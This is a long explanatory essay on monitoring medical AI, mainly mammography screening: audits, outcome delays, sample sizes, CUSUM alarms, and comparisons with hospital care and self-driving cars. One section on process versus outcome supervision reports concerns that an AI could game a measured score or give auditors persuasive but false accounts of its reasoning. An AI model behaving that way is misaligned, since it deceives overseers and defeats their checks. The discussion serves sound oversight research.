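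The second example is an audit plan for an AI that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. The AI first runs in shadow mode, where clinicians do not see its results, and later in ordinary use. In the simple version, staff review every chest X-ray the AI flagged and calculate how many flags were correct. In the fuller version, software searches the radiologists' reports for mentions of pneumothorax and compares them with the AI's results, and an expert radiologist settles the disagreements.

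During the shadow phase, this shows how much the AI could add. If experts confirm 100 cases and the AI flagged 8 that the original reports had missed, the College's "enhanced detection rate" is 8%. In an invented example from the College, disagreement between the AI and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which would prompt a review of those cases. But the audit treats a case as correct whenever the AI and the report agree, so a collapsed lung that both missed counts as a true negative. The College also accepts that an audit meant only to detect change over time may not need experts to settle every disagreement, provided that staff use the same method each time.

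The other two cases concern software updates. At one breast screening site, a routine upgrade of the mammography system changed the contrast and processing of the images. The AI's recall rate tripled, to nearly half of all mammograms. The clinical team noticed this from the recall rate, without waiting for cancers or re-reading any images. Further analysis traced the problem to the new image characteristics, and a new threshold for flagging brought the recall rate back to normal. The recalibrated AI still had high sensitivity for cancers found at screening and for interval cancers. A threshold that is too high can also produce a normal recall rate by missing cancers, so it was essential to check the AI against known cancers from past patients' records.

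In the last case, a hospital updated the software that measures lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan that may be early cancer. Staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans and found that they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Counting lung cancers would have taken years to reveal a problem and might never have done so, because the likely effects of the change include unnecessary or badly timed scans. But staff found the disagreement without an expert and needed one only to decide which version was right.

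These cases only partly support the claim that repair needs expert case review. Somebody had to understand images, scanners and software well enough to find each fault, and a statistician with a list of interval cancers could not have done it. But people first noticed the two update faults in the numbers, and tracing the causes took technical knowledge at least as much as skill in reading scans. Expert re-reading is probably more important for a fault that leaves the totals almost unchanged, such as overlooking one uncommon kind of tumour. A radiologist who saw five of those missed tumours side by side might notice what they had in common, and a developer would then know what to test.

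Many clinics cannot afford to maintain this ability. The American College of Radiology reports that US providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and that most practices, particularly small ones, will have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. The bodies that want experts to keep checking therefore admit that much of the checking will not happen under present arrangements.

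### Supervising the process or the outcome

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a more general version of this dispute. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, distinguishes two ways to build an AI. Developers can train the whole system to produce good results and judge it by those results, or they can break the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step.

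Their example of the second approach is a review of whether iron supplements help a particular person. The AI would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one was randomised and covered similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A supervisor can check every step without waiting to learn whether the supplements worked. Stuhlmüller and Byun think this approach makes AI more useful for tasks whose results arrive late or never, such as long-range forecasting. They also think it is safer, because an AI trained to score well on a measured outcome may find ways to raise the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

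The point about late results applies directly to mammography. The point about gaming applies less, because a mammography AI that is fixed after training cannot change its behaviour to lower its count of interval cancers. Its developers could still tune it to the wrong measure. For example, if a health service rewarded a high cancer detection rate, the developers might set the AI to flag more slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

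Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the main reply in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. He imagines an AI that thinks privately, prints out its next step and then carries it out, while people audit some of the printouts. Nothing guarantees that the printout reflects the thinking behind it, so in his view the supervisors hope they are seeing the real process but have no plan to make sure of it. Discussing a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, he adds that an AI trained to win the auditors' approval may learn to write persuasive explanations, and eventually false ones where the auditors cannot check. He also expects this kind of supervision to make advanced AI much less capable.

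Stuhlmüller and Byun partly concede the point about capability. They say that training a whole system on results almost always does better on any single measure, and that structured systems are much worse in computer vision. Reading mammograms is a vision task, and a weaker AI would miss more cancers. There is some contrary evidence from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model for grading solutions was much more reliable when trained with feedback on each step than with feedback only on the final answer. But OpenAI also says that nobody knows how far this extends beyond mathematics, where people can check each line of a solution. Radiologists have no comparable list of steps from the image to the diagnosis.

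Re-reading a mammogram is also probably not supervision of the process. The radiologist looks at the same image as the AI and gives her own answer. She can do this within days, without waiting for an interval cancer, so the argument for supervising processes supports her work in that respect. But she does not see how the AI reached its answer, because the software gives her only a score and some marks. A developer could add written explanations, but Byrnes's worry that they might not be the real reasons would then apply. A radiologist who ignores them and reads only the image avoids that problem, but she can then say only that the AI was wrong, and someone else has to work out why.

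## How long the outcomes take to arrive

A radiologist can re-read a mammogram the day after the appointment. Statisticians who use outcomes to check whether an all-clear was right must first wait for the end of the follow-up window, the time a programme allows for a missed cancer to come to light. Then somebody has to record any cancer, link it to the earlier mammogram and analyse the figures.

The window depends on how often a programme invites women, so it is two years in Sweden and three in the United Kingdom. *Breast screening*, the English programme's guidance on interval cancers, also tells services to review any cancer diagnosed within 40 months, because some invitations go out late. The Dutch programme aims to invite women every two years but has allowed gaps of up to three since 2020 because of a lack of capacity. *Monitor Dutch breast cancer screening programme 2024* (2025), from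 the Dutch public health institute RIVM, gives the average gap between invitations as 32.6 months in 2021 and 27.8 months in 2024. A longer gap leaves more time for cancers to appear between screens, so the Dutch interval cancer rate can change with the appointment schedule even if the readers perform as well as before.

### The Swedish trial's calendar

Researchers in the MASAI trial enrolled the first woman on 12 April 2021 and the last on 7 December 2022. Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results on 30 January 2026, nearly five years after enrolment began.

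| Stage | End of stage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling and screening the women | December 2022 | 20 months |
| Following the last woman for two years | December 2024 | 24 months |
| Waiting for late registry entries, as planned | June 2025 | 6 months |
| Analysis, peer review and publication | January 2026 | nearly 8 months |

The whole process took just over four years and nine months. (Lund University says that follow-up ended in December 2025, but the enrolment dates imply December 2024.) The earlier reports needed less follow-up, so figures on radiologists' workload came out in 2023 and a fuller analysis of cancer detection followed, both well before the interval cancer results. Kristina Lång says many Swedish regions had already begun to introduce AI-supported screening by the time the final results appeared.

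A health service that monitors its own AI does not have to wait for peer review, and it can start counting outcomes before all the women have had their mammograms. But national programmes are not much faster in practice.

### Slow and incomplete records

The Dutch report of November 2025 gives recalls and detected cancers for 2024, but its latest figures for interval cancers cover women invited in 2021. Doctors had found 2,410 of these cancers, in 0.27% of the women given an all-clear. Part of the delay comes from waiting for the next invitation, which some women screened in late 2022 had not yet had when analysts extracted the data in April 2025. RIVM also attributes the delay to a renewal of the programme's computer systems, which has made outcome data from 2020 onwards late and incomplete.

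Dutch screening radiologists went almost five years without adequate information about what happened to the women they had recalled or cleared, according to two radiologists writing in the magazine of the Dutch radiological society (NVvR, 2024). The gap began when the new software went live in 2019 without its reporting and evaluation modules, because development costs had risen too far. A link to the national pathology archive, which had been under discussion for at least fifteen years, began working in late 2020 but then stalled over privacy law until early 2023. Hospitals could also report results through an online portal, but staff had to retype them from patients' records and few hospitals used it. Regular reports resumed in early 2024.

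Australia and England also publish interval cancers years after other screening results. In Australia, AIHW's *Latest BreastScreen Australia performance indicator results* gives recalls and detected cancers for 2023 alongside interval cancers for women screened from 2018 to 2020. In England, in 2021 the published data covered women screened between 2010 and 2016, according to *A pilot analysis to determine impact of round length on interval cancer* (Wallis, Murphy and colleagues, 2021).

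Late records do less damage than incomplete ones, because a missing interval cancer makes the readers look more accurate than they are. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme in England, Wales*, collected the first national figures, for women screened from 1997 to 2003. In the earlier years the rate differed more than twofold between regions, and some of the low rates probably came from offices that did not routinely exchange data with their cancer registry. One region's rate appeared to fall over the period, but the researchers had to leave out a quarter of its latest cancers because it was not known whether they were invasive.

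### How many women a faulty AI would screen first

Suppose an AI becomes the sole reader in the programme of 100,000 screens a year and is faulty from its first day. It will have read 200,000 mammograms by the time the women screened that day have two years of follow-up, and 300,000 by the time all the women screened in the first year do. Allowing six months for late registry entries brings the total to 350,000. With the British three-year window, the total would be 450,000.

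If the fault doubled the number of visible cancers missed, from 44 a year to 88, the AI would have given a false all-clear to about 154 more women by the time the Swedish-style count was ready. Some of them would already have been diagnosed. The service could still help others by re-reading the mammograms of the roughly 200,000 women who had not yet returned for another screen. At the speeds German radiologists reached in PRAIM, that would take between about 2,100 and 3,700 hours, so a service that relied on outcomes would suddenly need expert readers once its monitoring detected the fault.

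Routine re-reading could reveal the fault sooner, but not as quickly as the one-day turnaround suggests, because only 88 of some 98,000 all-clears were visible misses. A radiologist would have to read about 1,100 of those mammograms, on average, to find one.

### Counting before the window closes

A service does not have to wait for complete follow-up, because some interval cancers appear within months. How many appear early depends on the interval between screens:

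| Programme | First year after screening | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, every two years | 29% | 60% | 11% (later) |
| Australia, every two years | 36% | 64% | not counted |
| England, Wales and Northern Ireland, every three years | 19% | 39% | 42% |

The Spanish figures come from *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, which covers 1,653 interval cancers. The others are calculated from the yearly rates that AIHW and Bennett and colleagues report. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* covers 260 British interval cancers, of which a similar share (20%) were diagnosed in the first year and half in the third.

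For the programme of 100,000, assume that a third of the 176 interval cancers appear in the first year after screening and two thirds in the second, spread evenly within each year. The table gives the number diagnosed at each point after the AI takes over, for an AI as good as the radiologists and for one that misses twice as many visible cancers:

| Time since the AI took over | Women screened | Interval cancers, good AI | Interval cancers, faulty AI |
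|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50,000 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 year | 100,000 | 29 | 37 |
| 18 months | 150,000 | 73 | 92 |
| 2 years | 200,000 | 147 | 183 |
| 3 years | 300,000 | 323 | 403 |

After two years almost no women have complete follow-up, but the gap between 147 and 183 is already nearly as large as the gap between 176 and 220 that women from the first year will show after three years. Counting early exposes a faulty AI about a year sooner and spares 100,000 women a reading by it. A six-month registry delay would move every row of the table six months later.

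The early count also contains a slightly higher share of errors. The Spanish radiologists reviewed 1,012 of the interval cancers and classed 28% of those from the first year as visible misses, compared with 22% from the second year and 18% from later. This makes sense, since a tumour already visible on the mammogram was further along in its growth.

The service must compare each early count with the number it would expect after the same months of follow-up. If an AI had been in use for a year, comparing its 29 interval cancers with the usual 176 would make it look misleadingly good. The English *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* avoid this by setting separate limits for each year after the screen, starting with fewer than 0.65 invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year. They also state that a single screening service needs at least three years of data before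 its own figures are likely to be meaningful.

### Early indicators

While it waits, a service can watch early indicators such as the recall rate and the cancer detection rate. In England, provisional recall rates are due six weeks after the end of each quarter, and provisional cancer detection ratios two months after each half-year. A local clinic can count its recalls every day.

The recall rate is good at exposing sudden technical faults, such as the one that tripled recalls after the upgrade the Royal College of Radiologists describes. But the rate can look normal even when an AI recalls the wrong women. It also depends heavily on how a service sets up the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences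 to the triage threshold and how readers settle disagreements.

A higher recall rate also doesn't reliably mean fewer missed cancers. In Flanders, recalls at regular repeat screens fell by about 5% a year between 2002 and 2016 while cancer detection stayed level, according to *Flemish breast cancer screening programme*. A modelling result cited in *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* suggests that English readers find 99% of the cancers screening can detect once they recall 7% of women at a first screen and 4% at later ones. Above those rates they find very few more, mainly less aggressive forms of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

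The cancer detection rate is closer to what matters. If the faulty AI misses 44 extra cancers a year, the programme detects 456 instead of 500, a fall of 9%. But the rate also changes for other reasons. RIVM's counts imply that Dutch detection fell from 0.83% of participants in 2021 to 0.72% in 2024, a fall of about 13%, although late results will raise the 2024 figure slightly. A likely cause is that the average time between screens shortened from 34.5 to 30.3 months, leaving less time for new tumours to develop. A change like this could easily mask a fault of the size imagined here.

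A rise in detection is harder to interpret than a fall. MASAI had 76 extra detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the rise in detection correctly indicated a benefit but greatly overstated its immediate size. Bennett and colleagues compared regions and found little relationship between interval cancer rates and an age-adjusted detection ratio. This is weak evidence against using the ratio as an indicator, because gaps in the registry data could have hidden a real relationship.

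Biopsy yield is the share of biopsies that find cancer, and the positive predictive value of recall is the share of recalled women who have cancer. In PRAIM, 17.9% of recalled women in the AI group had cancer, against 14.9% in the other group, and biopsy yield was a relative 9% higher. Both measures can improve when an AI recalls too few women, so a service has to read them alongside the detection rate. If the AI in the programme of 100,000 recalled only the 1,000 most suspicious cases and found 400 cancers, its positive predictive value would rise from 26% to 40%, but it would miss 100 cancers that the radiologists would have found.

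Tumour size and stage help to show whether an AI finds cancers early enough to matter. Under the English standards, 55% of invasive cancers should measure less than 15 millimetres. The standards also advise services to check whether pathologists have been rounding measurements up to 15. Even these data are often incomplete. In the Dutch report, the stage was known for only 79% of detected cancers, and drug treatment before surgery may make some tumours appear less advanced than they were.

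Small tumours are easier to cure partly because many grow slowly. If an AI found more slow tumours and missed more fast ones, its recall and detection rates could stay steady and the cancers it found would be smaller than before. The harm would appear later, among the interval cancers. Counting the fast-growing, high-grade cancers it detects would give some warning, but these are a minority of cases, so the count would be small.

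The link from early indicators to deaths is even less certain. The English standards tell services to detect non-invasive cancers on the assumption that this reduces deaths in the long run, but acknowledge that no firm evidence confirms it. Outside breast screening, a large trial of a blood test for many cancers uses the number of late-stage cancers over three years as its main outcome. *Clinical significance of a multicancer screening trial with stage-based end points* calls this use of stage unprecedented and says it raises questions about how to interpret the results for screening policy.

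### Software that changes before its outcomes arrive

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*). Its 2026 results therefore apply to software that radiologists used in 2021 and 2022, and a hospital that buys a later version has to assume that the changes did no harm.

Changing an AI's settings causes the same difficulty. *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening* describes how the Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI on 18 November 2021 and let a single radiologist read any mammogram that scored 5 or less. The region raised the limit to 7 on 3 May 2022, less than six months later, when no woman screened under the first rule had completed two years of follow-up. The study compared workload and screening results before and after AI was introduced, allowing at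 least 180 days for biopsy and surgery results to arrive.

If a manufacturer replaced its AI every January in the programme of 100,000, the first version would have about 29 interval cancers attributed to it when it was replaced. The complete count for its 100,000 women would be ready halfway through the fourth year, when the fourth version was already in use. The updates to PRAIM's software suggest that this pace is realistic for at least one product.

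A service can reduce the problem by keeping old mammograms whose outcomes it knows. Before installing a new version of the AI, staff run it on these images and count how many of the known cancers it flags, including those that earlier readers missed. This takes days and needs no radiologist to judge the images again. It works best when only the AI has changed, because new scanners or new image-processing software can make the stored mammograms a poor guide to the ones the AI will read next. The Dutch renewal that interrupted outcome reporting also replaced all the programme's medical equipment, so the old images became less representative just as new outcomes stopped arriving.

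### Where the outcome arrives quickly

These difficulties are much smaller when the outcome is known soon after the AI's decision. If an AI forecasts tomorrow's rainfall, meteorologists can check the forecast tomorrow. If a hospital uses an AI to predict which patients will need intensive care within 24 hours, staff can check most predictions the next day, although treatment prompted by a warning may prevent the event it predicted. A hospital that assessed 300 patients a day would expose about 300 of them to the AI before the first results arrived, compared with 200,000 women in the breast screening programme. It could also test each new version of the software on fresh cases within days.

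The same contrast exists within breast screening. False all-clears may take years to come to light, but false alarms do so within weeks, because English services aim to offer at least 95% of recalled women an assessment appointment within three weeks of the mammogram.

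## How many cases it takes to detect a rare error

Even with complete follow-up, a high count of interval cancers could mean a worse AI or bad luck. The programme of 100,000 screens expects 176 a year. Chance alone gives that figure a standard deviation of about 13, so a year with 150 or 202 would be unremarkable even if the AI, the women and the record-keeping had stayed the same. A count of 195 would therefore be very weak evidence that the AI had got worse.

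Statisticians therefore decide in advance how large a rise they want to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong, then calculate how many screens that takes. By convention they use a two-sided 5% test, so a sound AI has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse than expected. They also usually set statistical power at 80%, so monitoring detects a real rise of the chosen size four times out of five.

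### The arithmetic of a 20% rise

Let m be the number of interval cancers expected with a sound AI, and let a faulty AI multiply it by r. A count of rare events has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average. The service sets its alarm at 1.96 standard deviations above m. The faulty AI's average count is rm, and it will pass the alarm 80% of the time if that average is 0.84 of its own standard deviations above the line:

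rm − 0.84√(rm) = m + 1.96√m

Solving for m gives

m = ((1.96 + 0.84√r) / (r − 1))²

For a 20% rise, r is 1.2 and m is about 208. At the Swedish rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, about 118,000 screens would produce 208 interval cancers on average. With the faulty AI, the same number of screens would produce about 249, and the alarm would sound above 236. The same formula gives the first two columns of figures below for other rises.

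| Rise in interval cancers | Number expected with a sound AI | Screens needed if the normal rate is known | Screens needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 808 | 459,000 | 937,000 |
| 20% | 208 | 118,000 | 245,000 |
| 25% | 135 | 76,000 | 161,000 |
| 50% | 36 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 5,600 | 13,000 |

The 25% row shows the AI that misses twice as many visible cancers. Halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of screens needed, because the formula divides by the square of r − 1.

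The third column applies only if the service knows its normal rate exactly, which few do. The Swedish rate is based on 93 cancers, and Gommers and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 1.42 to 2.15 per 1,000. A 20% rise would bring it to 2.11, still inside that interval. A service could get a more precise baseline from many years of its own records, if little else had changed in those years. Otherwise it has to count interval cancers in a comparison group at the same time. Chance then affects both counts, which is why the last column is about twice as large.

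Even the Swedish MASAI trial was small by this standard. With about 53,000 women in each group, a trial would detect a true 20% rise in interval cancers only about one time in four. MASAI could still rule out a rise much above 18% because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A service may never have seen a very rare error, such as its AI clearing a mammogram with a large, obvious tumour. Suppose staff have found no such case among n mammograms. If the error has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3. The error rate could therefore be as high as about 3/n.

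By the rule of three, if no errors occur in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, and say it holds for more than 30 cases. A clean record over 10,000 mammograms is therefore compatible with up to 3 errors per 10,000, or 30 a year in a programme that reads 100,000 mammograms a year.

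The 3/n rule also applies to expert case review. If a radiologist re-reads 1,000 randomly chosen all-clears and finds no missed cancer, the rate of visible misses could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, nearly seven times the ordinary rate in the programme. But 3/n is an upper limit, usually far above the best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits gives an even more pessimistic result.

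### A failure confined to a few women

An AI may read most mammograms well and fail completely on one kind. Suppose it misses every cancer in 2% of women, perhaps those with breast implants or those imaged on one model of scanner. If these women get cancer at the usual rate, the 2,000 of them in the programme have 13 or 14 cancers a year. Radiologists would have found 10 of those at screening, and the other 3 or 4 would have been interval cancers anyway.

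If the AI misses all of these cancers, the programme's interval cancers rise from 176 to 186 a year, or about 6%. Detecting that rise against a known baseline takes about 1.4 million screens, or 14 years of the programme. In that time, the fault would give about 140 women a false all-clear.

The fault is easy to see if the service counts the group separately, because 13 or 14 interval cancers a year is about four times the usual number. If the service investigated whenever the group had nine or more, a sound AI would trigger an investigation in about 1% of years and the faulty one in about 92%. If it divided all its women into 50 such groups, it would have to raise the limit to 11 to keep the yearly chance of any false alarm near 5%, but it would still have a 79% chance of catching the fault from the women screened in a single year.

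But someone must have named the group beforehand, and the records must show who belongs to it. Statisticians can't trace a problem to one scanner model if the registry doesn't record the model. Searching for the group afterwards is much less reliable, because even with a sound AI, about ten in every 1,000 groups of this size would have nine or more interval cancers by chance.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat this as an unsolved problem. They note that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients, and they describe the task as searching all groups above a minimum size for the one where accuracy has fallen most. They also propose a test that compares patients' characteristics and the AI's correctness together across two periods, so it could detect a fault in one group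 even if the average stayed level. The test requires data on whether the AI was right in each case used, which a screening service doesn't have for two years. They acknowledge that it also requires more cases as the number of characteristics grows.

Expert case review can reduce the number of screens needed to detect the error. Radiologists would otherwise have found the 10 extra cancers, so these would raise the number of visible misses from 44 to 54 a year. If reviewers sorted the interval cancers perfectly, the service would need about 370,000 screens to detect that rise, compared with 1.4 million if it counted all interval cancers together. That would still take almost four years, unless the reviewers noticed the pattern sooner.

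These figures assume that every cancer the AI misses comes to light before the next screen, but many would not. MASAI's results suggest that perhaps one in seven of the extra cancers found with AI support would otherwise have surfaced within two years. That ratio is very uncertain, and the extra cancers were probably harder to see and slower to grow than the ones radiologists ordinarily find. But if only half of the missed cancers surfaced in time, the overall rise would be 3%, and detecting it would take about 5.6 million screens. The separate count would show 8 or 9 cancers instead of 13 or 14. The other half would stay hidden at the next screen too if the same AI read it.

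### A running total that raises an alarm

The sample sizes above suit a single test at a planned date. A service monitoring its AI wants to check every month and does not know when a fault might begin. If it tested each month's count separately with the 1.96 limit, a sound AI would set off a false alarm in about a quarter of years. Each test would also leave out the data from earlier months, so a modest rise that lasted all year might never trigger an alarm.

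A control chart is a running statistic that raises an alarm when it crosses a set limit. The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over time:

S₀ = 0

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of interval cancers among women screened in month t, and k is a reference value between the counts expected from a sound AI and a faulty one. Each month the service adds the new count to the running total, S, and subtracts k. If the result is below zero, it resets S to zero so that a long run of low counts cannot hide a later fault. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit, h.

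For the programme of 100,000, a sound AI gives about 14.7 interval cancers a month. An AI that misses twice as many visible cancers gives about 18.3. Halfway between them is 16.5, so that is k. Under the sound AI the total tends to fall by 1.8 a month until it reaches zero, and under the faulty one it tends to climb by 1.8 a month. With h set at 15, an invented run might look like this, with the fault starting in month 4:

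| Month | Interval cancers | Count minus 16.5 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 16 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 22 | +5.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 18 | +1.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 17 | +0.5 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 21 | +4.5 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 20 | +3.5 | 17.5, alarm |

The alarm comes from the results accumulated over several months, because no single month is unusual. Even the 22 cancers in month 6 are a total that a sound AI would reach or exceed in about one month in twenty.

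A higher limit h gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect the fault. By a standard approximation, a limit of 15 gives a false alarm about once in 17 years and detects this fault after about 8 months of screening. A limit of 10 shortens the delay to about 6 months but gives a false alarm about every 5 years. A limit of 20 gives one only about every 55 years but lengthens the delay to about 11 months. If a false alarm means calling back radiologists to re-read thousands of mammograms, a service might reasonably accept the longer delay of a higher limit. If it only means checking the scanner settings, the service should probably choose a lower one.

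These delays add to the two and a half years it takes to complete a month's count, so with h at 15 the alarm would sound a little over three years after the fault began. A service can chart incomplete counts earlier if it lowers k to match the shorter follow-up, but those counts include fewer cancers.

CUSUM charts can also track measures that don't depend on patient outcomes. Dolin and colleagues cite earlier research that used them to track changes in the inputs of medical AI. Such a chart can react within days, but a change in the images does not necessarily make the AI less accurate. A CUSUM of interval cancers reacts the same way to a faulty AI and a rise in the number of women at high risk, unless statisticians adjust the expected count for the patients' risk.

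### Heart attacks in two hospitals

*Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) compared two ways of telling whether one hospital treats heart attacks better than another. One was to count deaths. The other was to check patients' records for the treatments that trials had proved to save lives, namely aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors.

They assumed that 30% of patients would die without any of these treatments, and estimated from the trials that the best possible use of all four would cut this to about 14%. They then imagined two hospitals, each with 450 heart attack patients a year. The patients, the ambulances and the diagnostic methods were identical. Hospital A gave none of the treatments, and hospital B gave them to enough patients to reduce its death rate. Mant and Hicks calculated how much data would reveal the difference, with the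 same 5% test and 80% power as above:

| Death rate in hospital B (30% in hospital A) | Data needed on deaths | Data needed on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | 12 patients in each hospital, under two weeks |
| 25% | 3 years | 27 patients in each hospital |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

In the last row, a hospital saves one more life per 100 heart attack patients, a worthwhile improvement that would take 73 years of death data to show. Deaths are a poor guide because most heart attack patients survive even without the treatments, and some die even with them. By contrast, each suitable patient who did not get aspirin is direct evidence about treatment.

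Mant and Hicks favored death rates by assuming perfect adjustment for differences between patients and using generous estimates of how many lives the treatments save. But their example also favors comparing treatment rates, because hospital A treats no one, so any treatment at hospital B stands out. If A instead treated half of its patients and B treated 56%, the difference would again be one death per 100 patients. By the same formula, detecting the difference in treatment would take about 1,000 patients in each hospital, or just over two years, while detecting the difference in deaths would take almost 60 years. Comparing treatment would still be much faster, though by less than in the original example, where it took four months and comparing deaths took 73 years.

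The same arithmetic applies to AI. An outcome with many causes responds weakly to any one of them, and most interval cancers would have occurred however well the AI read the mammogram. A service can likewise measure something closer to the AI's own work, such as how many known cancers it flags in stored mammograms. If the faulty AI flags 67% of cancers where the radiologists flagged 74%, a test set of about 370 known cancers would have 80% power to detect the drop. Only about seven of those would come from the 2% group in the earlier example, so someone would have to add more cancers from that group deliberately.

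The proof that the step being checked matters does not carry over to specialist AI. Trials had shown that aspirin saves lives after a heart attack, so if a patient had not received it and there was no medical reason to withhold it, an auditor knew that something had gone wrong. No trial has identified comparable steps in the reading of a mammogram. The nearest equivalent is an expert's second reading, and the expert may be wrong. Mant and Hicks warn against monitoring a process without evidence that it improves outcomes. They also concede that their method would overlook influences it does not measure, such as the skill of the team that treats cardiac arrests. An AI could similarly pass every check its auditors had thought of and fail in some other way.

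### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of an AI judged by its outcomes. They are judged by how often they crash compared with human drivers, and no expert driver reviews each turn of the steering wheel. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles this comparison would take.

When Kalra and Paddock did their analysis, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles, all without a death, to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing that they were safer with 80% power would take more than 11 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over 500 years to cover that distance. Less serious events need fewer miles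 because they are more common, so showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take about 161 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before they sold the cars.

Ten years later, driverless cars have covered enough miles to measure some outcomes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure means about three such crashes where human drivers would have had roughly 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

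This was possible because the difference was so large. Kalra and Paddock's figures were for a 20% improvement, but by their formula, showing an 80% reduction in injuries would take only a few million miles. That would still be far too few miles to detect a modest difference in deaths, and Waymo says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately. Its mileage in a single city can also be too small. In Atlanta, its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two, so the record is weak evidence that the cars are safer.

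These are Waymo's own figures, though it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes were serious enough to include, keeping only 22% of 736. They could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others do not publish their mileage.

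A screening service can use outcomes to settle whether an AI is better than people if the difference is large and the AI handles enough cases. The service also needs a reliable count of cases to divide by and the same definition of failure for the AI and the humans. The IIHS comparison also depended on people still driving, which provided 222 billion miles of human driving from the same period and places. A screening programme where an AI reads every mammogram would have no such comparison group.

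Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions, because splitting the miles would reduce the statistical power. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the total could hide a recent version that was worse. Breast screening has the same problem, because collecting enough cases can take longer than a software version lasts. A programme of 100,000 women needs about 14 months of screens to detect a 20% rise, and the software in the German study had ten updates during the study. Waymo relies on its own tests before release to check newly updated software, and a screening service can similarly test updates on its stored mammograms.

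### Who has enough cases

The Dutch figures for 2021 imply about 890,000 all-clears, so a national programme can be nine times the size of the hypothetical one here. The table shows how long services of different sizes would take to screen enough women, assuming the Swedish interval cancer rate and a known baseline. These times do not include the follow-up window.

| Rise in interval cancers | One hospital, 10,000 screens a year | Programme, 100,000 a year | National programme, 900,000 a year |
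|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 25% | 8 years | 9 months | 1 month |
| 20% | 12 years | 14 months | 7 weeks |
| 6% | 140 years | 14 years | 19 months |

By monitoring outcomes, a single hospital can detect only a catastrophic failure. A programme of 100,000 women can detect a serious general decline in performance, but only a national programme might detect a failure confined to 2% of women from its total count. Many other specialist AIs are harder to monitor because no national programme for them invites the whole population and records everyone's outcomes.

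Small services can pool their records. If ten hospitals used the same AI and sent their outcomes to one registry, together they would have as many cases as the programme of 100,000. Pooling would help most with the small groups. At one hospital the 2% group has 200 women, and about one interval cancer is expected among them every three years. Across ten hospitals the group has 2,000 women, enough to expose the fault within a year of screening.

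But pooling works only if the hospitals count the same way, and gaps in the records probably distorted the first English regional figures. The hospitals would also have to use the same version of the same product, with similar settings, or the registry would be averaging results from different AIs.

Pooling can also hide a local fault. Suppose the AI misses twice as many visible cancers as usual in one of the ten hospitals, because of that hospital's scanner, and works normally in the other nine. Interval cancers rise by 25% at that hospital and by 2.5% in the pooled total. Detecting the change would take more than 70 years using the pooled total and nearly eight years using the hospital's own count.

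## Telling a worse AI from a change in the patients

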